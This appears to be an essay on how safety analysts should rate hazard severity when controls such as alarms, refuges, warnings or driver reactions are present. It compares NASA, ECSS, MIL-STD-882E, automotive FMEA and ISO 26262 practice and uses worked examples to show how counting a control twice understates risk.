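The most obvious reason is that controls fail, and some hazards can disable the control an analyst is counting on. A NASA safety bulletin (2023) gives an example. Uncrewed commercial rockets carry a flight termination system, which destroys the rocket when controllers or the onboard software trigger it. Its designers made sure it would fire when needed, but gave it fewer safeguards against accidental firing than a crewed system would have. On a crewed flight, an accidental firing would defeat the emergency escape system. NASA therefore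 requires the termination system to tolerate two faults without firing accidentally when firing would lead directly to the loss of the crew. An analyst who lowered the severity rating because the crew could escape would be relying on equipment that the hazard disables.

The rating also determines how good the other controls must be. ECSS requires three independent inhibits for a function that could cause a catastrophe if it operated at the wrong moment, and two if the consequences would be critical.

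As an example with invented numbers, suppose a valve could release toxic vapour into a crew cabin. Each inhibit on the valve fails on one mission in 100, independently of the others, and a safe haven fails to protect the crew one time in 20.

| Design | Chance of a release per mission | Chance of a fatal release per mission |
|---|---|---|
| Three inhibits and a safe haven | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 20,000,000 |
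| Three inhibits, no safe haven | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Two inhibits and a safe haven | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 200,000 |

If the safe haven lowered the severity to Critical, designers could remove an inhibit. A fatal release would then be 100 times as likely as with three inhibits and the safe haven, and five times as likely as with three inhibits and no safe haven. With these figures, building a safe haven and then counting it in the severity rating would leave the crew worse off than not building one. But if the safe haven failed less than one time in 100, it would protect the crew better than the third inhibit does.

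A lowered rating can also hide the reason for keeping the control. Suppose the plant rates the gas release Marginal because of the refuge. Five years later, a new manager who wants to use the refuge as a storeroom looks up the hazard and finds that the worst expected result is a few lost work days. The rating doesn't show that this result depends on the refuge. The manager would be much less likely to convert the refuge if the record showed Catastrophic before controls and listed the refuge as one of those controls.

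This last reason supports good record-keeping as much as it supports the unmitigated rating. A Marginal rating with a prominent note that it "assumes the refuge is available" would also warn the manager. But people often copy ratings into summaries without the notes, so it seems safer for the rating itself to reflect the possible deaths.

### Bell's objections and the replies

Bell's article, which used the safety net as an example, argued against a broader rule than the European one. Trainees and people he audited in construction, rail, manufacturing and the public sector had told him that their safety departments never let them reduce a severity rating. He accepted that the rule might be well meant, since preventing an event is better than softening its consequences, and that some outcomes, such as those of a building fire, will always be dire. But he thought the rule was technically wrong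 and led to bad risk management.

His best example is a company that coats metal with zinc and cleaned the metal with a strong bleach solution that had damaged workers' skin. The company redesigned the bath and changed the process so that less solution reached anyone's skin, which lowered the likelihood of harm. Managers also tried weaker solutions and found that a much weaker and cheaper one cleaned the metal equally well. A splash of the new solution did far less damage.

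One reader called the example "spurious" because the company had swapped one substance for another and the original bleach was as harmful as ever. Another replied that the assessment was of the task, which no longer involved the strong bleach. Much of this repeats the earlier disagreement over how to state the event.

One reader more usefully proposed assessing the process afresh after any fundamental change. The analyst gives the new process its own rating before controls, leaving the old rating unchanged. The new rating is lower because the solution is weaker. Another reader argued that the purpose of refusing to reduce severity is to send the assessor back to the hazard, to eliminate it, shrink it or replace it with something less harmful.

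Re-rating gives the zinc company full credit for the weaker bleach without crediting gloves or warning signs. It also agrees with the European ECSS standard, under which designers are to reduce severity by substituting a less threatening hazard. A safety department that refuses to re-rate after a substitution is wrong, and it discourages the kind of improvement the rule should encourage.

Suppose the gas plant's owner switches to a gas that makes people's lungs sore for a few days but can't kill them, and that a release is as likely as before. The new rating before controls is Marginal and Occasional, which is 3C. An analyst who keeps the lethal gas and counts the refuge as if it always worked also gets 3C. But if the alarm doesn't sound during a release, workers exposed to the new gas lose a few days' work, while those exposed to the old gas may die.

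Machines can become less harmful too. In the comments, Bell mentioned a prosecution involving the doors of the Millennium Falcon, the spaceship from *Star Wars*. He would have made the doors close slowly, built them mainly from soft wood or aluminium instead of steel, and put a rubber pad along the bottom. These changes reduce the harm a door can do to someone underneath it, so they would justify a new rating.

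Bell's example of a noisy motor fits less neatly. The motor stood above a production area, and the company couldn't move it outside without causing a nuisance. A quieter motor would have cost too much. The remaining options included soundproofing the motor, moving long jobs away from it and providing protective equipment. Bell argued that together such measures would reduce the potential extent of the harm as well as its likelihood, so that rapid and significant hearing loss was no longer foreseeable.

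Soundproofing changes the source, so the analyst can easily re-rate the hazard. Moving the jobs is harder to rate, because hearing loss often builds up over time and there may be no single event to rate, so severity depends on the dose. For this kind of harm, ECSS sensibly has experts such as a medical board set the exposure levels that separate no hazard from a critical one and a critical one from a catastrophic one. An analyst could apply similar limits to the noise that workers would receive in the new layout. It would be more cautious to count ear protection only in the rating after controls, since it works only when people wear it properly.

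Bell also complained that managers who believe they can't change an awful outcome may stop an activity they could have made safer, and may not learn to think creatively about prevention. Recording ratings before and after controls addresses much of this complaint, because an improvement appears as a lower likelihood of the awful outcome.

A control's benefit doesn't always appear in the code, though. If the plant's protection worked three times in four, it would prevent most of the fatal releases, but the code would still be 1C. The form also wouldn't show any progress if a better refuge reduced the expected deaths from six to one. Where the analyst can estimate the probability and the number of deaths, writing them beside the categories would help a lot.

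A rule that controls must always lower the severity rating can be just as bad. One of Bell's readers had made workers less likely to touch 25,000-volt cables, but the safety department of a large infrastructure contract refused to sign the assessment unless it also showed a lower severity. Touching a cable would presumably still have been fatal, so the department was demanding a false rating.

Bell also objected that a severity rating that can't change keeps some risks permanently on a "worry list". People then get used to high ratings and stop taking them seriously, and managers spend time on the wrong problems. This is a fair criticism of any organisation that sets its priorities by unmitigated severity. Ranking hazards this way would work particularly poorly in the European scheme, because only two categories cover harm to people.

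The European standard, ECSS, uses severity differently. It bases its requirements for functions on severity alone, but analysts using it rank safety risks by combining the severity of a consequence with its likelihood.

More precise analysis can also shorten the list of top-rated items. Engineers may divide a function into smaller ones if only some of them can cause the worst event, and ECSS does not treat this as taking credit for a control. The software handbook gives the example of a star tracker, an instrument that works out which way a satellite is pointing. Its software as a whole might be in Category B, but closer analysis might show that only the component for start-up and memory management needs to be in that category. ECSS notes that this greatly reduces the effort of meeting the requirements for critical software.

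## Testing whether a control lowers severity or likelihood

A form that records ratings before and after controls still needs a rule for the second severity rating. In most cases, it is enough to ask whether the worst harm would still be possible if the control failed. If it would, the control only makes that harm less likely, and the severity rating should stay the same. If it would not, the control has lowered the severity.

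The zinc company's weaker bleach lowers severity because nothing in the bath can burn skin the way the old solution did. Storing less gas also lowers severity if the remaining amount is too small to kill anyone. Halving the stock doesn't change the severity if half the gas would still kill everyone in the workshop.

An alarm, a refuge and an escape route lower the likelihood of harm but not its severity. The detector may be broken, the refuge door may jam, or gas may fill the corridor before anyone reaches the exit. Workers then face the same release they would have faced without protection.

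A worker inside the refuge suffers less harm than one outside it, but only when the refuge works. The test covers the case where the refuge fails, because that is when the worst harm occurs.

A substitution can also fail, for example if a supplier delivers a drum of the old, strong bleach with the wrong label. The drum brings back a danger the factory had removed, whereas when an alarm fails, the lethal gas was in the pipe all along. The analyst can give the wrong delivery its own line in the assessment, with its own likelihood and controls, such as testing each drum on arrival. The line for ordinary splashes can then keep its lower severity.

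### Helmets, airbags, harnesses and blast walls

Some controls, such as helmets, act at the moment of injury and seem to reduce harm directly. Suppose one in ten objects that strike heads on a building site would kill a bareheaded worker, and one in fifty would kill a worker in a helmet. The helmet makes death five times less likely per strike, but a heavy enough object still kills. For the test, then, a control "fails" whenever it doesn't prevent the worst harm, whether because it broke, nobody put it on or the blow was too strong.

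The helmet also means that many strikes cause bruises instead of fractures, but a line that covers only fatal strikes leaves that benefit out. If the benefit matters to the decision, the analyst can add a second line for non-fatal injuries.

The test gives the same result for an airbag as for a helmet. An airbag needs a working sensor, electronics and an inflator, and some crashes are too violent for it. A fall-arrest harness, which stops a worker partway through a fall, fails if the worker hasn't clipped it on, if the anchor pulls out or if the line is long enough for the worker to hit the ground first. Like the safety net, it makes a fatal impact rarer. Moving the job to a low platform, however, removes most of the height. That can justify a lower severity rating, although even short falls occasionally kill people.

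A blast wall is the hardest case. It has no sensor or power supply, and nobody has to do anything for it to work. If engineers built it to withstand the largest explosion that the stored material could produce, it is hard to describe how it would fail during that explosion. It seems fair to let the wall lower the severity rating for people who are always behind it.

But that credit holds only while the owner keeps the stock below the amount the wall was built for and nobody works on the explosive side. A wall with a door that someone must remember to shut is much more like the refuge. An analyst who lowers the severity because of a wall should therefore write these conditions beside the rating.

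The wall example also shows a weakness in the test. Almost any control could conceivably fail, so "possible" has to mean something like "credible", and analysts will sometimes disagree about what is credible. The test is still useful because most disputes are about alarms, refuges and human reactions, which fail often enough that few people would deny that their failure is credible.

### What the US military standard allows

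MIL-STD-882E is more permissive. Its "system safety design order of precedence" lists five kinds of protection from most to least effective. Engineers should eliminate the hazard if they can, and move down the list only when the options above are not feasible or not sufficient. The table applies the list to the gas plant.

| Kind of protection | Example at the gas plant | What the standard lets it lower | Is a fatal release still possible if it fails? |
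|---|---|---|---|
| Eliminating the hazard by design | A gas that isn't toxic | Removes the hazard | No |
| Altering the design | Too little gas in the pipe to kill anyone | Severity, probability or both | No, while the limit holds |
| Engineered features or devices | A valve that shuts when the flow surges | Severity or probability | Yes |
| Warning devices | The gas detector and alarm | Not stated directly | Yes |
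| Signs, procedures, training and protective equipment | An evacuation drill and gas masks | Not stated directly | Yes |

The standard and the test differ on the third row. The standard allows an engineer to lower the severity because of the shut-off valve, but the test does not, because a valve can stick. The standard's wording on warnings is even looser. It calls for signs and training where warning devices "cannot adequately mitigate the severity or probability" of a mishap, which implies that a warning can sometimes mitigate either.

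Other parts of the same standard support the test. The standard rates a mishap Catastrophic if it "could result in" death, and a gas release could still cause death even with an alarm. It is hard to see how an engineer applying that definition could rate the release Marginal, regardless of what the order of precedence permits.

The two can be reconciled if the order of precedence is read as a list of ways to reduce risk and the severity table as the rule for rating it. An engineered device can then lower the severity when it limits what could happen. A narrow fixed opening in the pipe, which restricts gas flow without moving parts, might qualify where the valve would not. The department doesn't spell this out, and a program that lowers the severity rating because of the valve is not clearly breaking the standard.

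Engineers working to the standard must record the expected risk reduction for each option in a hazard tracking system, then confirm by analysis, testing, demonstration or inspection that the chosen measures work. But *Leveraging ISO 26262-2018 to Support MIL-STD-882E Compliance* (2025), a paper on using the car industry's safety standard in military projects, criticizes the military standard for giving "little definition" of which mitigation strategies suit which level of risk.

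### The expected harm from a gas release

Some arithmetic shows how much the choice matters. Let *f* be the frequency of the hazardous event, and *q* the probability that the control fails when the event happens. Let *H0* be the harm if the control fails and *H1* the harm if it works.

When the event happens, the control works with probability 1 − *q*, and the harm is then *H1*. It fails with probability *q*, and the harm is then *H0*. The average harm per event is therefore (1 − *q*)*H1* + *qH0*. Multiplying by the frequency of the event gives the average harm per year:

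Expected harm = *f*[(1 − *q*)*H1* + *qH0*]

This example uses a larger gas plant than the earlier examples, with ten people in the workshop. A release happens once a century on average, so *f* is 0.01 a year. The alarm and refuge together fail one time in ten, so *q* is 0.1. If they fail, all ten people die. If they work, there is still a one in ten chance that one person dies on the way to the refuge, so *H1* is 0.1 deaths.

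The average harm per release is 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 10 = 1.09 deaths. With one release a century, the expected harm is 0.0109 deaths a year.

An analyst who fills in one severity and one likelihood doesn't do this sum, but in effect multiplies one kind of harm by one frequency. There are four ways to do that:

| How the analyst counts the protection | Calculation | Deaths a year | Compared with 0.0109 |
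|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 0.01 × 10 | 0.1 | About 9 times too high |
| In severity only | 0.01 × 0.1 | 0.001 | About 11 times too low |
| In likelihood only | 0.01 × 0.1 × 10 | 0.01 | About 8% too low |
| In both | 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1 | 0.0001 | 109 times too low |

Ignoring the protection treats every release as if it killed ten people, when nine in ten don't.

An analyst who counts the protection only in severity assumes that it always works, and so leaves out the releases in which it fails. Those releases account for 0.01 of the 0.0109 deaths, or about 92%.

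Counting the protection only in likelihood leaves out the deaths that happen even when it works. These come to 0.0009 a year, so the result is slightly too low, but it is by far the closest of the four.

Counting a control in both severity and likelihood multiplies the frequency of releases where the protection fails by the harm from releases where it works, but the same protection can't both fail and work in one release.

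The severity-only figure is closer than the likelihood-only figure, however, whenever *q* is smaller than *H1* divided by *H0*, which here is 1 in 100. Suppose the plant's protection failed only once in 1,000 releases. The expected harm would be about 0.0011 deaths a year, and most of those deaths would occur on the way to a refuge that worked. The severity-only figure would be 0.001, which is nearly right, while the likelihood-only figure would be 0.0001, which is 11 times too low.

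So the arithmetic supports the test for ordinary alarms and refuges, but not for every control. For a very reliable control, the analyst needs a second line for the harm that remains when the control works. Lowering the severity on the only line would get the average about right but hide the possibility of ten deaths.

The formula also allows a more exact test, which is whether the control changes *H0*. An alarm can't, because *H0* is defined as the harm when the alarm has failed, but a smaller inventory can lower *H0* and usually lowers *H1* as well. If the plant cut its stock of gas enough to reduce both figures to a tenth, the expected harm would also fall to a tenth, or 0.00109 deaths a year. If it kept all the gas and made its protection ten times as reliable, the expected harm would fall only to 0.00199, because better reliability wouldn't prevent the deaths of people on their way to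 a working refuge.

Ten deaths at once every thousand years and one death every century both average 0.01 deaths a year, but many people would consider the first worse. The average hides this difference, which is another reason to write the number of possible deaths beside the category.

### How analysts come to count a control twice

Few analysts would knowingly make the last calculation in the table, but it is an easy mistake when severity and likelihood have separate columns, especially if different people fill them in. One engineer decides that the refuge limits the realistic outcome to a few lost work days. Another decides that the same refuge makes an injury unlikely, and each judgement sounds reasonable on its own.

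The problem may not show in the risk level. With the smaller plant's figures (a 1 in 200 chance of a release and protection that fails one time in 20), the two engineers would produce a severity of Marginal and a likelihood of Remote, or 3D. Counting the refuge only in severity would give 3C. Both codes are Medium in the US military matrix, so a reviewer who looks only at the risk level could not tell whether the assessment contained one mistake or two.

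The simplest check is to write next to each control which rating it changed and why. If the analyst lists the same refuge as lowering both severity and likelihood, they have to explain how it lowers each.

One change can sometimes justify lowering both ratings. If the plant replaced a long, wide pipe with a short, narrow one, a release would be less likely because there would be fewer joints to fail, and less severe because there would be less gas to escape. These are separate effects, so counting both is correct. This is presumably why the Department of Defense says that altering a design may reduce severity "and/or" probability. But it is an error to lower both ratings because of the single fact that the refuge usually works.

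### How the car industry scored a warning

Car manufacturers faced a small version of this problem in *failure modes and effects analysis* (FMEA). In an FMEA, engineers list the ways each part of a product, or each step in making it, could fail, along with the effects and possible causes. They then give each failure three scores from 1 to 10, where 10 is the worst.

- Severity is how bad the effect would be.
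- Occurrence is how often the cause is likely to arise, given the measures already taken to prevent it.
- Detection is how likely the company's tests and inspections are to find the problem before the design goes into production or the product leaves the factory.

Engineers traditionally multiplied the scores to get a *risk priority number* between 1 and 1,000. Brennan (2017), in *Economic Impact Failure Mode and Effects Analysis*, called the ambiguity of this number a major limitation of the method. The scores are ordinal. They rank failures but don't measure how far apart they are, so a severity of 10 doesn't mean twice as bad as a 5. Scores of 10, 2 and 5 multiply to 100, and so do 4, 5 and 5, although the first set could describe a fatal brake failure and the second a rattling door.

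The detection score covers only checks made before the car leaves the factory, so a dashboard light that warns the driver of a fault doesn't count towards it, despite the score's name. The light doesn't affect the occurrence score either, because it doesn't stop the fault from arising. It can therefore change only the severity score.

The older American scale gave a warning light credit in the severity rating. A failure that could endanger people scored 10 if it came "without warning" and 9 if it came "with warning". The scale belonged to a manual that Chrysler, Ford and General Motors developed through four editions, ending with *Potential Failure Mode and Effects Analysis* (2008) from the Automotive Industry Action Group (AIAG), an American trade body.

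Suppose a brake pipe could leak, with an occurrence score of 3 and a detection score of 4. Lowering the severity score from 10 to 9 because the car has a warning light reduces the risk priority number from 120 to 108. This credit is small, but it fails the test because the brakes can still fail at speed if the bulb has blown or the driver doesn't notice the light.

A warning belongs in the likelihood rating even when it comes from the failing part itself. Brakes may squeal or feel soft for weeks before they stop working, while a steering joint may snap without any sign. A more sympathetic reader of the old scale could therefore take "with warning" to describe how the part fails rather than a control that somebody has added. But the driver still has to notice the squeal and act on it, so the worst harm remains possible.

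AIAG and the VDA, the German car industry's association, dropped the distinction in the joint handbook they published in 2019. They wrote it mainly because suppliers that sold to both American and German manufacturers had to score the same failure on two different sets of tables. VDA QMC's *New global FMEA standard* (2018), a set of slides from the German association's quality centre, gives the draft severity scale. Anything that affects the safe operation of a vehicle or the health of people in or near it scores 10, with or without a warning. Breaking a regulation scores 9.

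In the 2019 printing, the scale for factory workers gave an "acute" risk to a worker's health or safety a 10, while a "chronic" one could score 8. AIAG (2020) later deleted both words in its corrections, so any health or safety risk to a worker scores 10.

Anyone reading an old FMEA needs to know which scale it uses. A 9 in an older file may mean that people could die after a warning light comes on, while a 9 in a newer one means that the car would not comply with a regulation. A company may use both scales, because VDA QMC allowed engineers to keep existing analyses in their original form, even when revising them.

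### Where the new handbook counts warnings

The handbook moved warnings to a supplementary analysis called FMEA-MSR, for "monitoring and system response", which covers faults that arise while customers are driving. It replaces occurrence and detection with *frequency* (how often the cause arises over the life of the car) and *monitoring* (how reliably the car or the driver detects the fault and responds in time). SAE International (2021), an engineering standards body, included a version of this analysis in its FMEA standard, J1739.

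The analysis keeps separate severity scores for the effect with and without the response. According to ReliaSoft's *FMEA > MSR*, a help page for FMEA software, the software sets priorities using the severity with the response if the monitoring score is 1, the best possible, and the severity without it otherwise. To comply with the handbook, Ansys, another software company, changed its product to use the lower severity when the monitoring score is 1.

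An engineer can lower the severity only if the car is practically certain to catch the fault. In the draft scale, this means a score of 1, which requires the system to detect the fault automatically every time and respond in time under any operating condition. A score of 2 is almost as demanding but covers only "relevant" operating conditions, and it does not lower the severity. The scale doesn't mention the driver until a score of 4, so a light that relies on the driver to react could not lower the severity, however good the light was.

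The rule also fits the arithmetic fairly well, since *H1* becomes the better single measure of harm when *q* is very small. But the handbook uses the same cut-off for every fault, and the right cut-off depends on how *H1* compares with *H0*. If the response leaves only a minor inconvenience, even a tiny chance of failure may account for most of the remaining harm.

A response that comes too late scores 10, the same as no monitoring. The limit is the *fault tolerant time interval*, which the 2019 printing defined as the maximum time the fault could last before a hazardous event. AIAG later corrected "maximum" to "minimum". If a steering fault can cause a crash anywhere from half a second to three seconds after it starts, a two-second response would have qualified under the first definition, even though it would sometimes come after the crash.

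The handbook also replaced the risk priority number with an *action priority* of High, Medium or Low, which engineers look up in a table. In the draft, a design fault with a severity of 9 or 10 and an occurrence of 6 or more is High, however good the detection. For faults on the road, a severity of 10 with a frequency of 5 or more is High even with a monitoring score of 2. VDA QMC's reason is that good monitoring produces warnings and unplanned workshop visits, which damage the reputation of the car and its maker. An analyst who looked only at the worst outcome would miss this damage, which occurs when the protection works.

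Software settings can reduce this consistency. In ReliaSoft's product, the handbook's severity rule is off by default, except in one profile designed for it, so two teams could enter identical scores for the same car and get different priorities.

### When a mechanism acts and nothing has failed

The formula for expected harm starts with a hazardous event, so it leaves out the harm a control can cause when no such event occurs. Abbas and Joyce (2017) included that case in *Methods for Analyzing Severity Mitigation in FMEA*, which compares three ways of analysing mechanisms, mostly software, that detect a failure and reduce its severity. They judged each method by whether it could capture three situations: a failure occurs and the mechanism acts, a failure occurs and the mechanism doesn't act, and the mechanism acts when no failure has occurred.

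In an invented example, a car's software limits the engine's power if the accelerator sensor sends an impossible signal. Let *g* be how often the software does this without cause.

| What happens | Result for the driver | How often |
|---|---|---|
| The sensor fails and the software limits the power | The car slows and the driver has to pull over | *f*(1 − *q*) |
| The sensor fails and the software does nothing | The car accelerates without the driver's input | *fq* |
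| The sensor works and the software limits the power | The car loses power without warning, perhaps while overtaking | *g* |

An engineer who gives the sensor failure a lower severity because of the software records only the first row. An engineer who rates the worst outcome and accounts for the software in the likelihood records the second. The third row isn't a sensor failure, so neither engineer would record it. It needs its own line, with the software's mistake as the cause.

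If *H2* is the harm each time the mechanism acts without cause, the full expression is:

Expected harm = *f*[(1 − *q*)*H1* + *qH0*] + *gH2*

The mechanism is worth having if it prevents more harm than it causes, that is, if *f*(1 − *q*)(*H0* − *H1*) is greater than *gH2*. In the ten-person gas plant, the alarm and refuge prevent about 0.089 deaths a year. False alarms that send ten people walking to a refuge would have to be extremely frequent or surprisingly dangerous to cause that many deaths. The harm prevented and the harm caused are much closer for a device that acts violently and is rarely needed. For example, an airbag that inflates on a clear road can cause a crash.

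Abbas and Joyce recommended one of the three methods. It covers all three situations, works with the existing FMEA format and links analyses consistently through any number of layers in a system. Linking analyses also matters for double counting, because different companies often analyse different layers. A sensor supplier might lower the severity of a sensor failure because the engine software will catch it. The car manufacturer might then start from that lower score and count the same software again in its monitoring score, although neither company counted it twice in its own analysis. To avoid this, the supplier can pass on a severity rating that leaves out the software, and the company that can test whether the software works can take credit for it.

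## Scoring the chance of escape on a scale of its own

When an analyst counts the alarm and the refuge in the likelihood rating, that rating combines how often gas escapes with how often people fail to get away. Some industries instead rate severity as if nobody escaped, then score people's chance of escape on its own scale. In the gas example, severity stands for *H0*, the harm when the protection fails, and the extra score stands for *q*, the chance that it fails.

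The best-known scheme that scores the chance of escape separately is ISO 26262, the car industry's standard for faults in electrical and electronic systems. A guideline to the first edition, ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 10* (2012), explains that the industry wanted the extra score because a fault in a car doesn't always cause an accident. The outcome depends on whether anyone is in a situation where the fault is dangerous, and on whether the people at risk can act to avoid harm. Aviation assessors, by contrast, include the crew's response in the severity class.

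### Severity, exposure and controllability

Car engineers rate a *hazardous event*, which is a fault combined with a driving situation, such as a car that jerks as it starts to cross a junction. They give each event three scores:

- *Severity* runs from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (fatal injuries).
- *Exposure* runs up to E4 and covers how often people are in a situation where the fault would be dangerous.
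- *Controllability* runs from C0 to C3 and covers how well the people involved can avoid the harm. A higher score means less control.

Controllability ratings assume an average driver in suitable condition with standard training, according to *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018). *Deriving a representative variant for the functional safety development* (2020) notes that an event is also controllable if nearby road users can avoid the accident, for example if a cyclist swerves out of the way.

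Engineers usually attach the following shares to the classes.

| Class | Name | Share of drivers who avoid the harm |
|---|---|---|
| C0 | Controllable in general | Practically all |
| C1 | Simply controllable | At least 99% |
| C2 | Normally controllable | 90% to 99% |
| C3 | Difficult to control or uncontrollable | Under 90% |

The last class is very broad. A fault that 85% of drivers can handle gets the same score as one that nobody can handle.

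The three scores together determine the *automotive safety integrity level* (ASIL), which runs from A to D. Adding them reproduces the standard's table. A total of 10 gives D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A. Events with a lower total, or with a zero for any score, get no integrity level. The results at the highest exposure, E4, are as follows.

| Severity | C1 | C2 | C3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| S3 | B | C | D |
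| S2 | A | B | C |
| S1 | None | A | B |

None of the three scores covers how often the fault itself occurs. The integrity level determines how much work the developers must do to keep the fault rare, because ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 3* (2018) applies different requirements at different levels.

*Estimating the Brittleness of AI* (2020) gives some typical results. An airbag that inflates without a crash is rated level D, as are some kinds of unwanted braking, acceleration and steering. Failed brake lights are rated level B, and the loss of the rear lights on both sides is rated level A.

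ISO is revising the standard. The third edition of *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 6*, which covers software, has reached the draft stage. *Evolution of Functional Safety* (2024), a presentation by the engineering company HORIBA MIRA, gave the last quarter of 2027 as the likely publication date.

### Counting the same driver action twice

Suppose a software fault makes a car accelerate by itself on a motorway. A crash at that speed could kill someone, so the severity is S3. Motorway driving is common, so the exposure is E4.

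If the car accelerates so hard that many drivers would crash before they could react, the controllability is C3, the total is 10 and the integrity level is D. If the acceleration is gentle and the brakes easily overcome it, at least 99 drivers in 100 might stop safely. The controllability is then C1, the total is 8 and the level is B.

The severity score should describe what happens to a driver who doesn't brake in time, and that driver may die. The C1 rating already accounts for braking. If an analyst also lowered the severity to S2 because most drivers would be braking when they hit something, and so would be injured but not killed, the braking would be counted twice. The total would then fall to 7 and the level to A.

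*Architecting Safe Automated Driving with Legacy Platforms* (2020) describes controllability as people's ability to act and "mitigate the severity" of a hazardous event. An engineer who took that wording literally could easily make the mistake of lowering both the severity and controllability scores.

Under the 2012 guideline, a product whose highest level is C or D needs a functional safety assessment, which examines the safety measures, the documents and the company's processes. At level B, the company may omit this assessment or make it less rigorous, but it must still review the safety plan, the test plan and the completeness of the overall safety argument, among other things. At level A, it must review only the hazard analysis and the other safety analyses. An analyst who counts the braking twice therefore removes several checks required at level B.

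A simple model shows how many deaths this could lead to. Suppose that a fault can occur once in a billion hours of driving at integrity level D, and ten times as often with each step down, although ISO doesn't define the levels by how often a fault occurs. Suppose too that one person dies whenever a driver fails to control the car.

| How the analyst counts the braking | Level | Faults per billion hours | Deaths if 99% of drivers cope | Deaths if 95% cope |
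|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | D | 1 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| In controllability only | B | 100 | 1 | 5 |
| In controllability and severity | A | 1,000 | 10 | 50 |

A fault that no driver could control would be in level D and would kill one person per billion hours. A controllable fault at level B would kill the same number if 99% of drivers cope. In this model, drivers' skill lets the company do less work for the same number of deaths, rather than making the car safer. That is reasonable only if drivers cope as well as the analyst claims. If 95% cope instead of 99%, five times as many people die, even though the form correctly shows where the analyst gave credit for drivers' skill.

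### Why the driver counts and the car's own protection doesn't

Engineers make this first rating for the system "without internal safety mechanisms", as *Deriving a representative variant* puts it. Even if the car's design already includes a monitoring program that detects the unwanted acceleration and cuts the power, the engineers ignore it when they choose the three scores.

The reason is the same circularity that arose with the gas alarm's software. Giving credit for the monitor would reduce how much the monitor itself is checked. Counting the driver doesn't create this loop, because the driver isn't something the company develops to an integrity level.

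ISO 26262 gives credit for the driver's reaction before it gives any for an automatic cut-off, which is a little odd because both the European space standards and the US military standard rank automatic devices above human action. The order makes sense for deciding how carefully to build the cut-off, but it would be a poor guide to which of the two protects people better.

Under a strict reading of the rule, a warning light that belongs to the system under analysis doesn't count in the first rating. The hazard shouldn't be rated C1 if drivers would brake in time only because the light came on. The analyst has to ask whether drivers would notice the acceleration from the car's motion alone.

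### Evidence for a controllability score

*Agonising Over ASILS* (2018), a paper on electric motors built into a car's wheels, singles out the difficulty of putting a number on controllability. One reason is statistical. Suppose a company tests a fault on 20 drivers and all of them stop safely. If only 86% of all drivers could cope, that result would still happen about one time in 20, so by the usual 95% standard of confidence the test doesn't even establish C2.

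If *p* is the share of drivers who can cope, the chance that *n* drivers chosen at random all cope is *p* to the power *n*. The company needs this chance to be at most 5% when *p* is at the boundary of the class. For C2, the boundary is 90%, so the company needs to test 29 drivers without a failure. For C1, the boundary is 99%, so it needs to test 299 without a failure.

Few companies will want to run such a large test for every fault and driving situation, so engineers will often have to rely on judgement. Tests can also overstate how well drivers react, because volunteers on a track probably expect something to happen, while a driver three hours into a motorway journey doesn't. Anyone scoring human intervention, including a person's review of an AI system's output, should check whether the test matches ordinary working conditions.

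One useful safeguard is that engineers rate the same fault in several driving situations and, when they combine similar safety goals, apply the highest integrity level to the combined goal. If the car could also accelerate into people at a crossing before the driver had time to brake, that event could keep the system at level D, no matter how optimistically the analyst had rated the motorway situation. The safeguard fails if the analyst makes the same optimistic assumption about drivers in every situation.

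### When nobody is driving

Controllability is hard to apply to self-driving cars. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) calls it "potentially problematic" for vehicles with no crew. *On the Application of ISO 26262* expects the score to generally rise to C3 once a car no longer needs a driver's constant attention, since the person inside may be unable to take over. The same fault then gets a higher integrity level even though the crash is unchanged. *Architecting Safe Automated Driving* notes that older parts, such as a braking system designed for a human driver, may inherit stricter requirements than their makers planned for, which raises costs.

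In *Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles*, Shinde, Hajieghrary and colleagues (2026) proposed a *transferability* score to replace the missing driver's reaction. It measures how well a car can hand control to a backup system that brings it to a safe stop in time. The classes run from T0, for a seamless transfer, to T3, for no workable backup. Analysts would have to choose the class using the lower end of the confidence interval for the success rate, and state which faults and driving conditions the evidence covers. A rating without that information would not count as complete evidence.

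The proposal also compares the backup that engineers designed with the one the car can achieve in a particular place. A car might have a T0 design that assumes it can pull onto the hard shoulder. If the shoulder is blocked, the car may have to stop in its lane, which could be T2. Under the proposal, a gap of two or more classes, as in this example, makes the claim invalid for those conditions unless the company changes the design or restricts where the car may drive.

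An analyst should treat drivers' reactions the same way, perhaps by separating what a driver does on an empty, dry road from what the same driver can do at night with a lorry alongside.

Analysts shouldn't use transferability to lower the integrity level, though, because the backup system is one of the car's own safety mechanisms, and the first rating excludes those. Shinde and colleagues present their scores as supplements to the standard. Using the scores as evidence that a finished backup works is safer than using them to justify a lower level.

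### Avoidance in machinery and control systems

ISO 13849-1, the standard for the safety-related controls of machines, has a similar score with only two values. The analyst picks P1 if people could avoid the harm under specific conditions and P2 if they could scarcely avoid it. P1 requires a realistic chance of avoiding an accident or greatly reducing its effect. The analyst considers how fast the danger develops, whether people can get out of the way, how skilled they are and whether someone supervises the work.

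The plant's press could take off a worker's hand, which is an irreversible injury, so it gets the higher of the two severity values. If workers also use the press often, P2 leads to level e, the strictest requirement for the controls, and P1 leads to level d. A press that closes in a fraction of a second should get P2, because nobody can pull a hand out in time. A slow press with its moving part in clear view might get P1. But the P1 criterion of "greatly reducing its effect" overlaps with severity, so an analyst who claims P1 because a worker would lose only a fingertip shouldn't also lower the severity for that reason. ISO revised the standard in 2023, so analysts should take the exact conditions from the current edition.

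The car industry adapted its safety standard from IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems. IEC 61508 has no binding scheme for classifying hazards, but it includes a *risk graph* as an example. The graph combines the consequences, how often people are in the danger area, the possibility of avoiding the event, and how often the event would occur without the safety system. Avoidance again has two values, "possible under certain conditions" and "almost impossible".

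A version of the graph that process plants commonly use gives credit for avoidance only if all of these conditions hold:

- Something alerts the operators when the safety system has failed.
- They have an independent way to shut down the process, or everyone can escape to a safe area.
- They have at least an hour between the alert and the hazardous event, or definitely enough time to act.

The gas release would almost certainly fail this test. The detector could break without anyone noticing, leaving workers without an alarm, and they have only minutes once the gas escapes. The refuge satisfies one of the three conditions. These conditions seem better than a broad judgement about whether people would "probably" escape, because a reviewer can check each one separately.

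### How the US military scores control over software

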